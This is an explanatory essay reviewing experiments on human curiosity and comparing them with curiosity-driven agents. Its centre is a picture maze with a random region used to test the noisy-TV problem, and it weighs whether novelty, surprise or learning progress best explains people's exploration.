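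No one appears to have documented a trap like the one in Montezuma's Revenge in a building game or in a system in use during 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that no such traps exist, because people found the room-switching, the skulls and the wall-tagging by watching agents play, and scores alone would not have revealed any of them.

The closest recent work uses curiosity in ways that make a trap less likely or harder to notice. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) trained two kinds of curious agent, with 13 runs of each, in an open-world game with health, an inventory and achievements to unlock. One used a reward built on RND, and the other used APT, which rewards variety. Their policies received labels for what was in each nearby cell instead of an image, so static could not appear in their input.

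*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) uses curiosity to search for interesting stretches of play in Game Boy games. The reward for each screen is 1 minus its similarity to the most similar screen in a store of earlier ones. The researchers train many agents with different settings, keep those with the highest total reward, and add their screens to the store for the next generation. This selection would favour any agent that had found an endless supply of unfamiliar screens. Storing those screens would then reduce the next generation's reward for the same behaviour, if the screens repeat.

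For systems in use, a simpler reason may be that few are curious in the required sense. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which concerns agents built on language models, lists four ingredients that computational accounts of curiosity share: a model that predicts the environment, updates to that model during the interaction, a reward for improving it, and actions chosen to earn that reward. If a system without such a reward behaves well, that is little evidence of how it would behave if developers added one.

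## Experiments with people

Researchers can't directly observe the reward function behind human curiosity, so they infer it from choices. They let people explore, then compare how well several candidate rules predict what people did. Hardly anyone watches static for long, which fits researchers' long-held belief that people are not prone to the noisy-TV problem. A television with interesting channels and a remote control is a harder test of that belief.

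### A maze of pictures with a random part

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a test from 61 pictures, three of which were goals. Each of the remaining pictures had three grey disks under it, and clicking a disk led to another picture. Six pictures formed a path to the goals. On each, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two trap pictures. The only way out of a trap was back to the start of the path.

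On the fourth picture of the path, the remaining disk led to the random part, which had 50 pictures. On each of these, two disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path, so people could leave at any time.

Participants had to find a goal five times. The researchers told them that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and paid them for each one they found. They did not tell participants that the end of the path led to the same goal every time, except for a chance of about one in a hundred million of reaching either of the others. A random draw decided what the reachable goal was worth to each person, so after the first round some had found the best goal and others the worst.

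The researchers recruited 63 participants on a Swiss university campus and analysed data from 57 of them. The reachable goal was worth 2 francs for 21 people, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

In the second half of the first round, people spent less time in the traps and more in the random part than in the first half. From the second round on, they could have collected their money in six clicks or fewer, but many went exploring instead. The less their goal was worth, the longer they searched and the larger the share of time they spent in the random part (correlation about −0.5 for both). The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth round as in the second. Some people in the 4-franc group kept visiting the random part although they had already found the best goal.

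Most participants knew much of the path by the end. When the researchers gave them a sheet of pictures and asked them to draw the connections, 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly, and at least three quarters got any given link right.

The evidence that the 2-franc group's interest did not fade is modest. The data come from 21 people over four rounds and are about 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one.

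The researchers' exclusions may also matter. They dropped two people who didn't finish and four who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks, which they interpreted as inattention. That may be right, but someone absorbed by the random part would also take many clicks. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group, so the analysis may understate the attraction among people with no money left to find.

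### Which rule fitted best

The researchers compared three intrinsic rewards. Novelty is high for pictures that make up a small share of everything the person has seen. Surprise is the surprisal of the new picture, given the previous picture and the click. Information gain is the change in the agent's estimates of where each click leads.

*Supplementary materials to “Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments”* uses simulations to check that the maze separates these rules. The simulations included 500 agents for each rule and 500 that clicked at random, and none of the agents had a reward for money. The curious agents were tuned to find the goal quickly in the first round.

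| Simulated agent | Median clicks to the first goal | Share of time in the random part, rounds 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 57 | Fell |
| Novelty | 68 | Rose |
| Surprise | 74 | Rose, and over half were stuck there in round 5 |
| Random clicks | 236 | Small and steady |

The 2-franc group matches none of these rows, because its search stayed about the same length. But people also wanted money, so the researchers gave each candidate model one part that learned the value of clicks for getting money and another that learned their value for getting the intrinsic reward. A fourth model had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its initial estimates of the money it would find were high. The researchers set each model's parameters using two thirds of the participants, tested the model on the remaining third, and repeated this until every participant had been in a test group.

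The novelty model was the best model for most participants, and information gain came second. The novelty model was also the best within each of the three groups. It predicted over 40% of clicks in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

Modirshanechi and colleagues define the novelty reward for a picture as minus the logarithm of its share of all visits. Suppose a person makes 40% of their visits to the random part, spread evenly over its 50 pictures, and 60% to the other eight, also spread evenly. Each random picture then has 0.8% of the visits and a novelty of about 7 bits, while each of the others has 7.5% and a novelty of about 3.7 bits. As long as the shares stay the same, so do these novelty values, even after ten thousand clicks. A bonus of 1/√*n* for the *n*th visit would fade over that time, as would RND's reward for 50 repeating pictures.

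An earlier experiment by the same group also favoured novelty. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Novelty is not surprise* that novelty drives people's exploration before they first find a reward, while surprise makes them learn faster. Each click in that experiment had a fixed result, apart from some abrupt changes. For an agent that expects fixed results, surprise and information gain both almost vanish after one try, as with the lever, so an experiment needs randomness to distinguish these two rules.

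### Choosing what to learn

Other experiments let people choose what to study. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) offered people several learning activities, one of which was impossible to learn. They considered two signals that could guide people's choices: how well a person is doing (such as the percentage of correct answers) and how much that has changed, which is the person's learning progress. Either signal takes little computation and could keep people from wasting effort on the impossible activity. Ten and colleagues found evidence that people do use learning progress.

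The measure of progress was the absolute change in a person's recent success, so getting worse counted as much as getting better. A learner with a short memory could therefore see progress in pure noise, although real progress elsewhere might be larger. Suppose someone guesses at an activity where half of all guesses are right, and compares the last five answers with the five before. By chance alone, the two scores differ by about 25 percentage points on average. With 50 answers in each score, the average difference is still about 8 points.

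Researchers disagree about whether to use absolute values when measuring learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue from machine-learning results that a formula without them may be suboptimal. Absolute values have the advantage of sending a learner back to a skill that is getting worse, where there is again something to learn. Chartouny and colleagues also say that only new experiments can distinguish between the existing interpretations of learning progress.

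Two further studies found a role for both learning progress and novelty. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) let participants move freely between environments with different sequences of events. People tended to stay where they were making more progress, and their next choice depended on how much progress they expected and how new the environment looked. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli and colleagues (2024) had 102 four-year-olds play a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. The children could switch characters at any time, and tended to pick ones that were newer to them and offered more progress.

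Both of these studies used noisy but learnable patterns, so neither included anything like a noisy TV. Of the experiments on learning progress described here, only the one by Ten and colleagues did.

### Why the results may differ

Participants in the picture maze were looking for money, while those in the learning studies were choosing what to practise. When an activity has right and wrong answers, people can see from their results that they are making no progress. Participants in the picture maze were not asked to predict anything, so they had no score to show them that there was nothing to learn from the random part.

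Participants could easily notice the randomness, since the same disk on the fourth picture led somewhere different almost every time. But this didn't rule out a better goal among the random pictures, and the researchers had said that better goals existed. If 1% of random jumps had led to one, a person would have had a 37% chance of missing it after 100 jumps. The instructions also said that the researchers could not tell participants whether the experiment was deterministic or stochastic, and participants did not know how many pictures there were.

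Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that the 2-franc group was economically rational to go on searching, but claim that people searched the random part too much. The 4-franc group is better evidence for attraction without hope of reward, but it had only 17 people after the exclusions, and only some of them kept exploring. These people also lost only time by making extra clicks.

Both kinds of result could be right. Dubey and Griffiths argue in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2019) that curiosity makes a person's knowledge more useful, and that the causal structure of the environment determines whether people are most attracted to very uncertain or moderately uncertain things. On this view, the same person could follow novelty in the maze and learning progress in the classroom.

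A mixture of rules would also make sense. In simulations reported in *Merits of curiosity* (Gruaz et al., 2024), agents seeking a combination of novelty and information gain always came close to optimal performance. This fits Poli and colleagues' studies, in which adults' and children's choices depended on both novelty and learning.

### What a fitted model can establish

Modirshanechi and colleagues' procedure always identified which of four rules had generated the choices of 60 simulated participants. The comparison only ranks those four rules, though, so it can't show that real people follow any of them. The winning model reproduced 43 summary measures of behaviour better than its rivals did, but the researchers call these replications "far from perfect".

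Modirshanechi and colleagues did not test learning progress as a separate candidate. They treated information gain as a stand-in for all rewards that fade with experience, including measures of progress. That is reasonable for progress in predicting the next picture, but less convincing for the kind of progress that Ten and colleagues measured, which depends on answers being right or wrong.

The models' weights on money and on curiosity could differ between the three groups, so the models could fit more exploration in the 2-franc group whichever intrinsic reward they used. This makes the comparison between rewards fairer, but it means the fit doesn't explain why hope increased exploration.

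Everyone in a group shared the same fitted parameters, although people explore very differently. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) warns that fitting a whole group can mix up the mechanisms that drive different individuals. Even if most people in the maze followed novelty, a minority may have followed information gain.

The researchers were more cautious in the journal paper than in its preprint, *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration* (2025). In the preprint, they concluded that people use "suboptimal but computationally cheap strategies". The journal paper describes the fitted models as tools for summarising thousands of clicks in about 30 parameters, and says the researchers can't confidently claim that the best model reflects how people think.

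Changing the maze would be a stronger test than adding models. If the random part had three pictures instead of 50, each would soon be familiar. If people still spent 40% of their time there, its pictures would have a novelty of about 2.9 bits, less than the path's 3.7. But their surprisal would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per jump, compared with almost zero on the path. Novelty-seekers should then lose interest in the random part, while surprise-seekers should not. Telling a second group that they could reach no other goal would show how much of the exploration came from the hope of finding one.

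### Claims that a reward is "human-like"

Designers of quite different rewards could use these results to call their rewards human-like. Hou and colleagues cite findings about people as the inspiration for Learning Progress Monitoring, and a supporter of novelty bonuses could cite the picture maze. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026), a review of artificial curiosity, describes human curiosity as greatest at intermediate novelty or uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with people's repeated visits to the least predictable part of the maze.

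Such claims are also partly circular. The idea that learning progress guides people came from artificial intelligence, as *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, a follow-up to the study by Ten and colleagues, points out. Oudeyer's humanoid robot practises whatever it is improving at fastest, and its surroundings include distractors it can't learn to control, such as another moving robot. Psychologists then looked for the same rule in people. Their experiments could have failed to find it, so the results are evidence, but people resemble the robot partly because researchers described both with the same small set of formulas.

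Rewards with the same name can also differ. The novelty measure that fitted people best depends on a picture's share of recent visits, because the model gives older visits less weight. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for any measure of how rarely a state occurs, including those in machine learning. But a count-based bonus that falls towards zero would give an agent less and less reason to return to the random part, and the 2-franc group did not behave that way.

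An agent that behaves like people isn't necessarily better for it. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their 4-franc group to people who keep scrolling through videos on social media when they have better things to do. They did not test this comparison, and they note that choosing among varied pictures differs from passively watching a flickering grey screen. None of these experiments shows that people would behave like an agent that collects surprisal from static.

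People also recovered from the distraction more reliably than some of the simulated agents. Sixty-one of the 63 participants left the random part and found a goal in all five rounds, while over half of the surprise-seeking agents were still in it after 3,000 clicks in the fifth round. Those agents had no money to collect, so the difference may reflect the value of an outside reward as much as human curiosity.
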